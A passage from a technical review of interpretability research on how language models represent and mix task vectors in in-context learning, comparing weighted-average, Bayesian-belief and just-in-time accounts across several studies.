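On the letter tasks, low accuracy is probably part of the reason the last-letter answers got so little probability. If the models had given the last-letter tasks no weight, that probability should have moved to the first-letter answers. Much of it went to wrong answers instead, as the formula predicts for a task with some weight but a low q. Models process tokens rather than letters, which makes spelling questions harder. Testing each model on prompts with only last-letter demonstrations would measure q directly.

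### A small model trained on one task at a time

Pretraining text includes lists that mix different relations, so a large model might have learned from them to split its probability. To test whether a model needs to see such lists, Xiong and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with about 86 million parameters from scratch on prompts that each contained only one task.

In one version, every input was a string of eight different characters, and the eight possible tasks were to output the first character, the second, and so on. For the input "q7mzk2xa", the answer is "7" if the task is to retrieve the second character and "2" if it is to retrieve the sixth. Each training prompt used one randomly chosen task throughout. The model learned to predict each answer from the demonstrations before it, by minimising this loss:

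loss = average over j of −log P(answer j+1 | first j demonstrations, input j+1)

After training, Xiong and colleagues mixed demonstrations of the second-character and sixth-character tasks and varied the proportion λ that came from the second-character task. The output probabilities roughly followed the mixing proportions. When λ was 0.5, each of the two correct answers got about half the probability.

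They repeated the experiment with a separately trained model and ten addition tasks, from adding 0 to adding 9, and got similar results. They tested this model on mixtures of adding 2 and adding 6, so the input 41 would have two correct answers, 43 and 47.

These tasks make the result more surprising than it first appears. All eight characters in an input are different, so a single demonstration identifies the retrieval task. A single demonstration also identifies an addition task, because subtracting the input from the answer gives the number added. From the second answer onwards, the model therefore never needed to divide its probability between tasks during training. No task the model has learned fits every demonstration in a mixed prompt, and the training loss did not reward responding to such a prompt by splitting probability in proportion to the demonstrations.

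The averaging built into attention is a plausible explanation for why the model produces the split by default. Xiong and colleagues also prove that a seven-layer transformer can weight tasks roughly by their share of the demonstrations, although this does not show that trained models do so.

The good calibration may not carry over to larger models. The small model was trained on all its tasks equally often, and they were about equally difficult, so little in its training would have biased it towards one task. Language models are trained on some tasks far more often than others. The experiment also measured only the output, so it does not show whether the model averages task vectors or combines the tasks in some other way.

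### Where the vectors from mixed prompts lie

For the internal evidence, Xiong and colleagues used Llama-3 8B and a variant of the method of Hendel and colleagues:

1. Run 100 prompts, each with 60 demonstrations of one task and a different query, and save the state at the final "=" after every layer.
2. Average the 100 states at each layer. This should remove most of what is specific to any one query.
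3. Patch each layer's average into 100 bare queries, and keep the layer that gives the highest accuracy.

The best layer was 14 for one set of tasks (copying the first item, copying the second, and adding the two) and 19 for another (translating two-digit numbers into French, German or Italian). Xiong and colleagues then extracted vectors from prompts that mixed the tasks in various proportions, and plotted them in two dimensions alongside the single-task vectors.

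The single-task vectors formed the corners of a triangle. Vectors from prompts with equal numbers of examples from all three tasks fell near the middle, and vectors from prompts with only two tasks fell near the line between those two corners. Their positions also tracked the mixing proportions, so the overall pattern is consistent with each mixed-prompt vector being a convex combination of the single-task vectors.

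However, the plot used linear discriminant analysis, which chooses the axes that best separate labelled groups of points. For a direction a, it calculates the ratio:

J(a) = (aᵀ B a) / (aᵀ W a)

B measures how far apart the group averages are, and W measures how widely the points scatter within each group. The method selects the directions with the highest ratios of B to W. The averages of three groups lie in a plane, so there are at most two useful directions, and a flat plot can show both.

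The state of Llama-3 8B has thousands of dimensions, and the plot shows only what lies in that plane. Suppose the vector from a mixed prompt is the average of the three task vectors plus a large component that appears only when a prompt mixes tasks. If that component is perpendicular to the plane, the plot will look the same as it would without it. The position in the middle is also ambiguous, because a state with no information about the task might land there. The two-task prompts are more informative, because there is no obvious reason for such a state to land between two corners and away from the third.

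Linear discriminant analysis can also exaggerate how distinct the groups are. With more dimensions than data points, it can find directions that separate the groups even when the labels are random. Tight clusters at the corners are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The positions of the mixed vectors are better evidence, provided the analysis did not use those vectors to choose the axes.

A more demanding test would use all the dimensions. If p(t) is the mixing proportion of task t and V(t) is its vector, the part of the mixed vector that the average fails to explain is:

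r = V(mixed) − Σ p(t) V(t), summed over the tasks

Under this account, the residual r should be short compared with the distances between the single-task vectors. Those distances are the relevant comparison because the similarities Opiełka and colleagues measured suggest that vectors from prompts in the same format share a large common component. A residual could therefore be small relative to the whole vector but still as large as the difference between two task vectors.

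Results from small models offer some reassurance about the method. Yan and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences such as rolls of biased dice, where a hidden setting serves as the task. When the states are close to a sum of an overall average, a vector for the task and a vector for the current token, discriminant analysis recovers the same task vectors as simple averaging, linear probes, or a principal component analysis that controls for the current token. The choice of method would then make little difference. This supports the Llama-3 8B plot only if that model's states have a similar additive structure, which the plot cannot establish.

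### Patching in an average of two vectors

The patching experiment is stronger evidence, because it tests what an averaged vector does. Xiong and colleagues took the vectors for two tasks, V₁ and V₂, and combined them:

V = λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂

When λ is 1, V is the vector for the first task alone, and when λ is 0.5, it is the midpoint between the two task vectors. They patched V into queries without demonstrations, such as "37@52=", at the layer where the single-task vectors worked best. For the copying tasks, the two correct answers to this query are "37" and "52". They averaged the output probabilities over 100 queries for each value of λ, then compared them with the outputs from real mixed prompts in which a share λ of the demonstrations came from the first task.

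Patching in the averaged vector produced task superposition. With this single vector, the model gave both correct answers non-negligible probability, and the balance between them shifted as λ changed. This also worked for a pair of translation tasks, into German and Italian, although irrelevant answers had a large combined probability. The two correct translations were still usually the two most probable answers.

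The outputs differed from those of real mixed prompts, though. For both pairs of tasks, the patched vector gave more probability to irrelevant answers, and the probabilities followed λ less linearly. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a convex combination of task vectors is enough to produce task superposition but does not fully explain it.

Averaging vectors should produce roughly this less linear response, because averaging logits does not average the probabilities. The table extends the earlier example of "Rome", "Italian" and an unrelated word to other mixtures, where λ is the weight on the set of logits that favours "Rome".

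| λ | Averaging probabilities: Rome / Italian / unrelated | Averaging logits: Rome / Italian / unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5 / 49.5 / 1.0 | 47.6 / 47.6 / 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 59.2 / 39.8 / 1.0 | 68.3 / 27.3 / 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 78.6 / 20.4 / 1.0 | 91.8 / 5.9 / 2.3 |
| 1.0 | 98.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |

Averaging the probabilities gives a straight line, while averaging the logits gives an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near the ends. The layers between the patch and the output are also nonlinear, so a real model will not follow these figures exactly, but its results with the patched vector should be closer to the S-shaped curve than to the straight line.

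That makes the behaviour of real mixed prompts the harder thing to explain. If the state in a mixed prompt were exactly the average with weight λ, and nothing else contributed to the answer, the two experiments would give the same curve. There are several possible reasons why they don't:

- The state from a mixed prompt may not be the average that the mixing proportions prescribe. Its weights might differ from λ, or it might have a component that none of the single-task vectors has.
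- In a mixed prompt, the layers above the patch can still attend to the demonstrations. In the patched run there are none. Hendel and colleagues found that a patched vector mostly prevails over conflicting demonstrations, which suggests that this route is secondary but not that it is absent.
- The patch overwrites whatever the state had already gathered about the current query, and replaces it with an average over 100 other queries. This could increase irrelevant answers even without any mixing.

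The ends of the curve, where λ is 0 or 1, help check for damage from overwriting. The vector there is not a mixture, so any irrelevant answers come from patching itself. Averaging could account only for irrelevant answers at intermediate values of λ that exceed the rate at the ends.

Patching the saved state from a real mixed prompt into the bare query would separate the other two explanations. If the result matched the patched average, the averaged vector would be a good description of the state, and the remaining difference from the full prompt would come from attention to the demonstrations. If the result matched the full mixed prompt, the state would have to differ from the average in a way that affects the output. Xiong and colleagues compared only the averaged vector with the full prompt, so both explanations are still possible.

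The outputs of real prompts are not perfectly linear either. In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues mention a sigmoid, or S-shaped, pattern in their superposition experiments. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues also found sigmoid curves in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as they increased the number of examples in a prompt (*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, 2025). Adding a steering vector to the model's activations shifted the curves. These curves are not directly comparable with those of Xiong and colleagues, because Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of examples rather than the mixing proportion, but they do show that a model's output can respond to demonstrations in a strongly non-linear way without any patching.

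### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have replicated the four findings on models released in 2025 or 2026. Xiong and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they studied the vectors in only one of them. A few later studies are relevant to parts of the case.

Extracting a task vector works on at least one newer family of models. *Can one extract and inject task vectors in language models?* (2026) used Gemma-3 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters to repeat parts of the just-in-time study by Li and colleagues. Patching recovered 74 to 115 per cent of performance on language tasks but only 15 to 28 per cent on algorithmic ones. The study patched one task at a time, so it does not test averaging. Its results suggest that a repeat of the averaging experiment on Gemma-3 should start with language tasks, because a failed average is weak evidence against averaging if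 the single vectors do not work.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that is closer to a mixed prompt in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They identified attention heads whose outputs, when converted into tokens, describe the task. For example, a head might produce "cities" on a prompt that asks for capitals. They call these lexical task heads and distinguish them from the heads that make up function vectors.

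They then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts with one ambiguous demonstration, such as "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name the producer, so the correct answer is Dodge, but North Korea could be either the Hwasong-6 missile's producer or its country. The model answered "America". Ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for the intended task than unambiguous prompts of the same length, and activated them less strongly. Heads for the competing task became more active.

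Yang and colleagues consider this consistent with task superposition, though they describe the evidence as initial. It also fits a convex combination in one respect. The weights must sum to one, so giving more weight to one task leaves less for the other. But the experiment measured how many heads were active and how strong their outputs were, and two tasks could compete in this way without the final state being an average of their vectors.

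*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) presents the most serious difficulty for the idea that the weights follow the mixing proportions. Jiao, Wang and Hu tested two Qwen3 models from 2025 and two slightly older Llama models. The models had to infer an arithmetic operation from demonstrations in one task and learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat", in the other. In each prompt, the researchers changed one demonstration so that it followed a different rule.

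Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average, and by up to 58 points on the arithmetic task. It still fell when seven demonstrations supported the correct rule and only one contradicted it. Among the arithmetic answers that changed from right to wrong, 81 per cent followed the minority rule in Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B.

This partly agrees with Xiong and colleagues. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's states, detected both rules in the middle layers. When Jiao and colleagues asked for the rule itself and used the logit lens, both rules gained probability in the late layers. In the last layer they report, the correct rule had a probability of 0.53 without the changed demonstration. With it, the correct rule's probability was 0.39 and the minority rule's was 0.22.

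But the minority rule got more probability than its share of the demonstrations would give it. Its 0.22 is about 36 per cent of the two rules' combined probability, while one demonstration is at most a third of any prompt with three or more. The loss of accuracy also suggests that the minority rule had too much weight. If the weights were seven eighths and one eighth, the correct answer should still be the most probable, and a model that always gave its most probable answer would lose no accuracy. Averaging vectors should protect the majority even more, since the S-shaped curve favours the task with the larger weight.

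The excess may arise after the model has formed its task vector. Jiao and colleagues found late-layer heads that reduced their support for the correct rule when the prompt contained a conflicting demonstration. They also found heads in earlier layers that attended disproportionately to certain positions. Disabling a few heads of these two kinds improved performance by more than 10 per cent.

The damage depended on the changed demonstration's position in the prompt, even though each demonstration was equally informative. Xiong and colleagues ordered their demonstrations randomly and summarised the results over 100 prompts, which would mostly hide an effect of position. The mixing proportions might therefore predict a model's average behaviour over many orderings fairly well, while the weights in any single prompt depend heavily on which demonstrations are in the influential positions.

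## The case that the weights are beliefs about which task is meant

If a mixed prompt produces a weighted average of task vectors, then on the belief account each weight is the probability that a particular task produced the text so far. This is hard to test in a large language model because nobody knows the correct probabilities for a natural prompt. Yan and colleagues instead trained small transformers on artificial sequences, where they could calculate the probabilities exactly and compare them with the models' internal states.

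Their simplest experiment uses loaded dice. Suppose die A lands on six half the time and on each other face 10 per cent of the time, while die B favours one in the same way. Someone picks a die at random, hides it and reads out the rolls. After a single six, the probability that the die is A is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. After a second six it is about 96 per cent. In general, if p(k, a) is the chance that die k shows face a, and n(a) counts how often a has come up, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability (the probability in light of the evidence) of die k as:

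α(k) = Π p(k, a)^n(a) / Σ Π p(j, a)^n(a), with products over the faces a and the sum over all dice j

The model is given only the rolls, so it has to infer the die to predict the next roll well. According to the belief account, its state after one six should contain A's task vector with a weight of 0.83 and B's with a weight of 0.17. Only one die produced the sequence, so the weights express uncertainty about which task is present rather than the presence of two tasks.

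### Four properties of the hidden state

Yan and colleagues define the task vector θ(k) at a given layer as a centred average:

θ(k) = E[h(t) | task k] − μ(t), as t becomes very large

Here h(t) is the state after t tokens, E[h(t) | task k] is its average over sequences from task k, and μ(t) is its average over all the tasks. Subtracting μ(t) removes whatever the tasks have in common, such as the effect of a shared format. They then describe four properties that the states might have:

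- **P0, stability.** In long sequences, the state depends only on the task and the current token. Two long sequences from the same task that end in the same token produce almost the same state.
- **P1, decoupling.** The task and the token make separate contributions, so h(t) ≈ μ(t) + θ(z) + ν(s), where z is the true task and ν(s) is a vector for the current token s.
- **P2, interpolation.** While the task is still uncertain, a convex combination of task vectors takes the place of θ(z). The state is then h(t) ≈ μ(t) + Σ β(t, k) θ(k) + ν(s), where β(t, k) is the weight on task k.
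- **P3, posterior alignment.** The weights match the posterior, so β(t, k) ≈ α(t, k).

If all four hold, the hidden state is the sum of the mean, the belief-weighted task vectors and a part for the current token. The weighted-average account is also compatible with P2, so only P3 distinguishes the belief account from it.

Yan and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two more transformer layers are enough to turn such a state into the correct average of the tasks' predicted probabilities. So the later layers can in principle avoid the S-shaped response that averaged logits would give, but the proof does not show that training produces such layers.

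### How closely trained models fit

Yan and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind. In the dice experiment, each task was a six-sided die with randomly chosen probabilities. In the regression experiment, each task was a hidden set of six weights, and the model had to predict an output equal to the weighted sum of six input numbers plus some noise. In the Markov-chain experiment, each task was a hidden table of the chances that each of six symbols would follow the one before it.

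For the main tests, each model learned three tasks. The dice and Markov models had six layers and 128-dimensional states, and the regression model had 16 layers. The table shows how the variance of the states was divided at the end of long sequences, with each share given as a range across the reported layers.

| | Dice | Markov chains | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the task and current token leave unexplained | 0.4–2.5% | 0.5–7.1% | 4.0–8.4% |
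| Share of the explained variance due to interaction between task and token | 0.3–1.3% | <0.1–51.2% | <0.1–11.7% |

The low unexplained variance supports P0, and the small interaction supports P1. The main exception is the Markov model, where interaction made up 42 and 51 per cent of the explained variance in the last two layers.

Yan and colleagues then fitted the P2 formula at every position and calculated R², the share of variance that the fit explains. R² was close to 1 in most layers and positions, but levelled off at 0.60 and 0.52 in the last two layers of the Markov model. These are poor fits, because the mean and the token part probably explain much of the variance by themselves. In a middle layer of the same model, R² was 0.90 with the real task vectors and still 0.58 with random vectors of the same length.

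The late layers seem to fit badly because they are preparing the output. Once the task and token were accounted for, the model's own logits explained only 4 to 5 per cent of the remaining variance in the first two layers, but 86 per cent in the last. The unique contribution of the task peaked at about 70 per cent in the middle layers and fell to 42 per cent by the end. A vector from a late layer may therefore encode the next prediction as well as the task, which is a good reason to extract task vectors from the middle layers.

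Results from the middle layers supported P3. In the Markov model, the task with the largest weight was also the most probable task at nearly every position tested, and the weights predicted the exact posterior with an R² of 0.98. With random vectors, the largest weight matched the most probable task at 72 per cent of positions, and the R² was 0.16.

### Setting the weights by hand

The weights could match the posterior without the model using them. To test whether they affect the output, Yan and colleagues removed the part of the state that lay in the plane spanned by the three task vectors. They replaced it with a mixture of the same vectors, with randomly chosen weights, and left the rest of the state unchanged. They then compared the model's output with the prediction a Bayesian with those weights would make.

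For the dice and Markov models, they measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the distributions diverge. Steering reduced it from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In the regression model, steering reduced the root-mean-square error from 2.8 to 1.1. Without steering, the models were still following the evidence in the actual sequence.

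Further tests on the Markov model suggest that the exact weights matter. Steering towards only the most likely task, instead of the whole mixture, left a divergence of 0.092. Swapping two of the task vectors left 0.143, and giving all three the wrong labels left 0.198, even though these changes kept the state in the same plane. The model therefore uses each vector for its own task and responds to intermediate weights, not just to which task is most likely.

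This intervention is cleaner than the patching experiment of Xiong and colleagues, which overwrote the entire state. But the setting is much easier, with three tasks and a vocabulary of six symbols.

### Tasks the model did not learn in training

Three task vectors cannot represent every possible die. The probabilities of the six faces must sum to one, so they can vary in five independent ways, but three centred task vectors span only two dimensions. To predict rolls from arbitrary dice, a model needs to represent information outside that plane.

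Yan and colleagues drew 90 per cent of their training sequences from three major tasks and the rest from up to 1,024 minor ones. With few minor tasks, the models behaved as if every sequence came from one of the training tasks. With many, they came closer to estimating the probabilities directly from the sequence. For dice, that estimate gives face a a probability of (n(a) + 1) / (t + 6) after t rolls, where n(a) is the number of times a has come up. The change seems to depend on how much data the model gets for each task. When Yan and colleagues kept each minor task's share of the data constant, the model continued to rely on the training tasks with as many as 256 minor ones.

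*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same two kinds of behaviour in transformers trained on regression, classification and a problem about drawing coloured balls from urns. The paper calls these behaviours memorising and generalising predictors. In the urn problem, the memorising predictor calculates which of the training urns the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor counts the balls of each colour and adds a small constant to each count. With a moderate number of training tasks, models started closer to the generalising predictor and moved towards the memorising one as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this shift to a trade-off in which memorising fits the training data better but is a more complex solution.

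In Yan and colleagues' models, the two behaviours depended on nearly perpendicular sets of directions. The researchers looked outside the task-vector subspace for the directions whose removal most damaged predictions on minor tasks, then tested how removing them affected major tasks and new ones. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each removal destroyed, averaged over middle layers.

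| Experiment | Task-vector subspace removed: major tasks | Task-vector subspace removed: new tasks | Other subspace removed: major tasks | Other subspace removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

This is a double dissociation, because each removal damages one ability and mostly spares the other. Some figures exceed 100 per cent because the researchers subtracted more than the whole component, which made predictions worse than they were with no context. Removing random directions destroyed only 2 to 3 per cent of the benefit on new tasks.

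Random directions in 128 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so near-perpendicularity alone would not be remarkable. But early in the training of a Markov model, the directions that mattered for new tasks overlapped with the task-vector subspace five to nine times as much as random ones would. The overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to handle new tasks, so training produced the separation.

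The account fails for a language of balanced brackets. Each task was a string of 20 brackets, such as "(())()…", scattered in order among random filler symbols. The model must track all the brackets so far to predict the next one, because no fixed number of recent tokens is enough. At positions that required matching a distant bracket, the task and the last three brackets left nearly all the variance of the state unexplained, so even P0 did not hold. The number of brackets still open left 58 to 84 per cent unexplained, whereas the full sequence of earlier brackets left only about 3 per cent. The state recorded progress through the string and contained no stable task vector to weight.

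Long dependencies are not a problem if their length is limited. The main results held for Markov chains in which each symbol depended on up to ten earlier ones. Demonstrations such as "France → Paris" should be easier still, because each one illustrates the task independently of the others. A task whose next step depends on everything done so far may be more like the bracket language.

### The same geometry in pretrained models

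Yan and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used a dozen word tasks from Todd and colleagues, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation, along with unnatural variants such as doubling the input word or spelling the answer backwards.

In 11 of the models, the space spanned by the task vectors explained 51 to 67 per cent of the variance for ordinary tasks at the best layer, and no more than 12 per cent for the unnatural variants. The best layers were 41 to 71 per cent of the way through the model. Gemma-3-4B was the exception, with 70 per cent for ordinary tasks and 41 per cent for the variants. Its task-vector space also explained 38 per cent of the variance for ordinary prose with no task in it.

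The weights became more concentrated on the right task as the prompts got longer. With five possible tasks, the largest weight was on the right one 18 to 32 per cent of the time after one demonstration, about what guessing would achieve, and at least 97 per cent of the time after four. By the end of a prompt with 20 demonstrations, the weight on the right task averaged 0.94 to 0.96 in every model. The slow start does not look much like an exact posterior, since a single pair such as "run: ran" is nearly enough to identify the task.

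The weight measures how closely a state resembles the average state on other prompts for the same task, so a weight near one also does not mean that the model can do the task. The models all reached similar weights, although their median accuracy on the first token of the answer ranged from 8 to 80 per cent. Yan and colleagues describe their evidence from pretrained models as observational because they did not repeat the steering experiment on those models.

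### Evidence that builds up with each example

Other evidence for the belief account comes from how models behave as a prompt gets longer. Bigelow and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked models whether they would say various statements. Each prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted one persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The researchers also added a steering vector for the persona at different strengths. They modelled the log-odds that the model adopts the persona as a sum:

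log[P(persona) / P(not persona)] = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The constant b is the model's initial leaning, N is the number of examples, m is the steering strength, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. (This α is unrelated to the posterior α(k) above.) For an ideal Bayesian with equally informative examples, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. The exponent makes it grow more slowly, in line with earlier findings on how models learn from long prompts.

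The persona becomes more likely than not once N reaches:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, this takes 16 examples without steering. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, it takes four. A modest intervention can therefore suddenly change behaviour when a prompt is already close to the threshold.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the crossover point N*, the correlation was 0.97. Results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The formula failed under strong steering, when the answers drifted towards 50 per cent whatever the prompt contained.

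These impressive fits do not establish that the model computes a posterior. The formula has four adjustable constants for each persona and describes averages over many prompts. Other mechanisms that add up evidence and pass the total through an S-shaped function would fit about as well. The study also did not test how models respond to mixed evidence, because every example in a prompt supported the same persona.

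Yan and colleagues looked for the corresponding belief inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They listed N statements by one of three personas, asked for another, and expressed the state at the end of the prompt as a combination of three persona vectors. For psychopathy, the results were:

| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
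| R² of the fit | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The rise from one third to 0.95 is less informative than it looks. With zero statements, the weight is one third by construction, because the three prompts are identical. The persona vectors came from other prompts with 128 statements, so a weight near one at the end mainly shows that these states are reproducible. The gradual rise in between is more interesting, but the persona vectors explained little of the variation along most of it.

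Yan and colleagues also tried the question-and-answer format with five personas, and found that the weight on the persona correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the model's answers as the number of examples changed. This links the internal weights to behaviour, although we would expect both to rise as a prompt gets longer.

### Twelve demonstrations against eight

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from sequences with a single task. A mixed prompt is a harder test, because it should affect a belief about which task produced the whole prompt very differently from an estimate of how common each task is.

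As an illustration, take a prompt with 12 demonstrations of task A and 8 of task B. Suppose that each demonstration is 100 times likelier under its own task than under the other, and that the tasks are equally likely to begin with. If a single hidden task produced all 20 demonstrations, with some errors, the odds in favour of A are:

100^12 / 100^8 = 100^4 = 10^8 to 1

A learner with this belief would give A practically all the weight. Now consider a learner that assumes each demonstration comes from A with some unknown probability, and starts with a uniform prior, in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If it can tell which task each demonstration belongs to, its estimate for the next one is:

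(12 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 13/22 ≈ 0.59

This is the generalising predictor that Wurgaft and colleagues describe for urns, with tasks in place of colours. Both learners follow Bayes' rule but are uncertain about different things.

| Demonstrations of A and B | Odds for A, if one task produced the prompt | Estimated proportion of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 11 and 9 | 10^4 to 1 | 0.55 |
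| 12 and 8 | 10^8 to 1 | 0.59 |
| 24 and 16 | 10^16 to 1 | 0.60 |

Only uneven mixtures can distinguish the two calculations. Xiong and colleagues' small models resemble the learner that estimates proportions, because their output probabilities roughly followed the mixing proportions. The vectors the team extracted from Llama-3 8B also resemble that learner. The team's larger models match neither calculation closely, but they too kept assigning probability to several tasks after 60 or more demonstrations.

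Assuming that each demonstration is only weak evidence does not make it plausible that the weights are beliefs about which single task is meant. A weight of 0.59 in the example would require each demonstration to be only about 1.1 times as likely under its own task as under the other. Twenty demonstrations of A and none of B would then give A a weight of only 0.86. That weight is implausibly low for Xiong and colleagues' retrieval tasks, where a single demonstration identifies the task.

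Slower accumulation of evidence does not help either. If the assumptions of Bigelow and colleagues extend to mixed prompts, the evidence for A is γN^(−α) multiplied by the difference between the numbers of A and B demonstrations. At a fixed ratio, that difference grows in proportion to N, so the evidence still grows as N^(1−α) and the weight on A still approaches one.

The conflict experiments of Jiao and colleagues support the same conclusion, because one contradictory demonstration lowered accuracy even when the other seven agreed. With the likelihoods above, the odds for the majority rule would be 10^12 to 1, so the contradictory demonstration should have made no difference. An estimate of proportions fits the result better, though it still gives the minority less influence than it had.

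In their one mixed test, Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 32 statements from two personas, psychopathy and interest in science, in seven proportions. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with its share of the statements, with a correlation of 0.985. They take this as a sign that the model can hold intermediate beliefs, but the weight looks more like an estimate of the proportions. If it were a belief about which one persona had produced the whole list, a split of 24 to 8 should have put nearly all the weight on the majority persona.

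The correlation is weak evidence of a straight line. With the same seven proportions, a weight that jumped from zero to one at the halfway point would have a correlation of about 0.96. Each statement may also have carried little evidence, since the weight on psychopathy was only 0.60 after 16 statements from that persona alone. The middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight, so a weak belief in one persona could produce a similar result. Longer prompts with the same proportions would help separate the explanations, because only a belief in one persona should approach certainty.

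The belief account could still work if the belief concerns the next answer instead of the whole prompt. A model trained on text that often switches between tasks would predict better if it estimated how common each task is. The account would then predict nearly the same weights as the weighted-average account. But this cannot explain the weights in Xiong and colleagues' small models, which were never trained on mixed prompts. Training on only eight or ten tasks also put little pressure on these models to learn the counting method that Yan and colleagues found in training with many tasks. The averaging built into attention is a simpler possible source of their weights.

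Dice would be a good way to investigate this further, because a random mixture of rolls from two dice is indistinguishable from rolls of a third die with averaged probabilities. Suppose 60 per cent of the rolls come from die A in the earlier example and 40 per cent from die B. Then 100 rolls should contain about 34 sixes and 26 ones. A model that treats all the rolls as coming from a single training die would favour A by odds of 5^8, or about 390,000 to 1, and predict a six half the time. A model that estimates the probabilities from the counts would predict a six about 33 per cent of the time. Yan and colleagues' interventions could then show whether the model uses intermediate weights on the two task vectors or the separate subspace for unfamiliar tasks.

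## The case that one vector holds only the next small piece of work

In both the weighted-average and belief accounts, the state before an answer summarizes all the tasks a prompt might contain. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the state usually covers only the next self-contained piece of work.

The experiments used pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the main ones were repeated on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. All 30 tasks were artificial. Fourteen had short answers, usually one word, and the other 16 had longer ones.

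### Where a usable vector forms

Each demonstration had the form "Q: Germany A: Berlin". Li and colleagues first extracted task vectors from the last colon, using much the same method as Hendel and colleagues. They then repeated this for the other formatting tokens: the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A". They patched each saved state into the matching token of the bare prompt, and searched for the best layer separately for each token.

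Patching worked reliably only at the last colon. On most of the 14 basic tasks, patching any other token gave an accuracy close to zero. Li and colleagues attribute the few partial successes, such as picking the first of five words, to answers that begin with the same token as the input.

Yet simple linear classifiers could identify the task almost perfectly from each of these tokens. They remained accurate on nine list tasks that all used the same kinds of words, which suggests they weren't just relying on vocabulary differences, such as those between a prompt about countries and one about fruit. The models therefore represent the current task throughout the prompt, while a state that can make a model do the task in another run appears just before each answer and then fades.

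The earlier tokens can still matter. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, copied states from prompts for one task into prompts that demonstrated another, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Copying the state at the last token of the final demonstration never changed the task, at any of the 28 layers. Copying the states at all the demonstrated answers, at layer 8, changed it 94 per cent of the time for their best pair of tasks. Copying only the states at the inputs had no effect. But copying the answer states worked at least half the time for only seven of 56 pairs, mostly those with similar output formats.

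Cheng and Zhang conclude that no single position carries the task. However, they did not patch the last token before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues and Li and colleagues found their vectors. The results are compatible if the evidence for the task is spread across the demonstrated answers and the model combines it at the last token when it is needed.

The vector at the last colon combines evidence from many demonstrations. Li and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations, and vectors from longer prompts restored more accuracy. On 12 of the 14 tasks, accuracy with the vector kept pace with ordinary few-shot accuracy as the prompts grew. The vector is local in the sense that it exists at one token, but it draws on the whole prompt.

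### Two tasks that a single vector could not carry

In the other two tasks, the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, so that "snake, gold, indigo" gives "two". The Gemma models got substantially better at counting with more demonstrations, but the vectors did not. Even with 32 demonstrations, patching recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in each of the three models.

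Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it might not condense into one state. The Qwen3 results complicate this explanation. Counting was again hard to transfer, but so were translating from English to French and picking the first of five words, and neither seems to require keeping track of intermediate results.

The method may also explain the poor counting results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that overwriting a state in a middle layer deletes whatever the earlier layers had put there. If the lower layers have already begun to count the colours in the query by the time they reach the colon, the patch would replace that partial count with a state from a prompt about different words. The new state would encode the task of counting but not the partial count for this query. Adding a vector instead of overwriting the state might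 avoid this problem, so the counting results do not prove that the task is too complex for one vector.

### Several tasks in turn

The main evidence for the just-in-time account comes from prompts that ask for several outputs. Li and colleagues used ten tasks with longer answers, such as giving the antonyms of three words or reversing a list. They also used six mixed-generation tasks, which combine different operations. One example is:

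> Q: upper, Greece, artists A: lower, Athens, artistes

The model has to give an antonym, then a capital, then a French translation. As before, Li and colleagues extracted a vector at the last colon of a prompt with eight demonstrations and patched it into a query with no demonstrations. They scored each output separately. To follow accuracy from one output to the next, they counted only the queries on which the model had got every output right with the demonstrations present, so a decline could not simply mean that the model was bad at the later subtasks.

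In the mixed-generation tasks, all the models did the first subtask well with the patched vector but mostly failed at the later ones. Likewise, when the task was to pick the first, middle and last of five words, the vector helped only with the first. Accuracy stayed higher when the model had to repeat one task, or reverse or shift a list.

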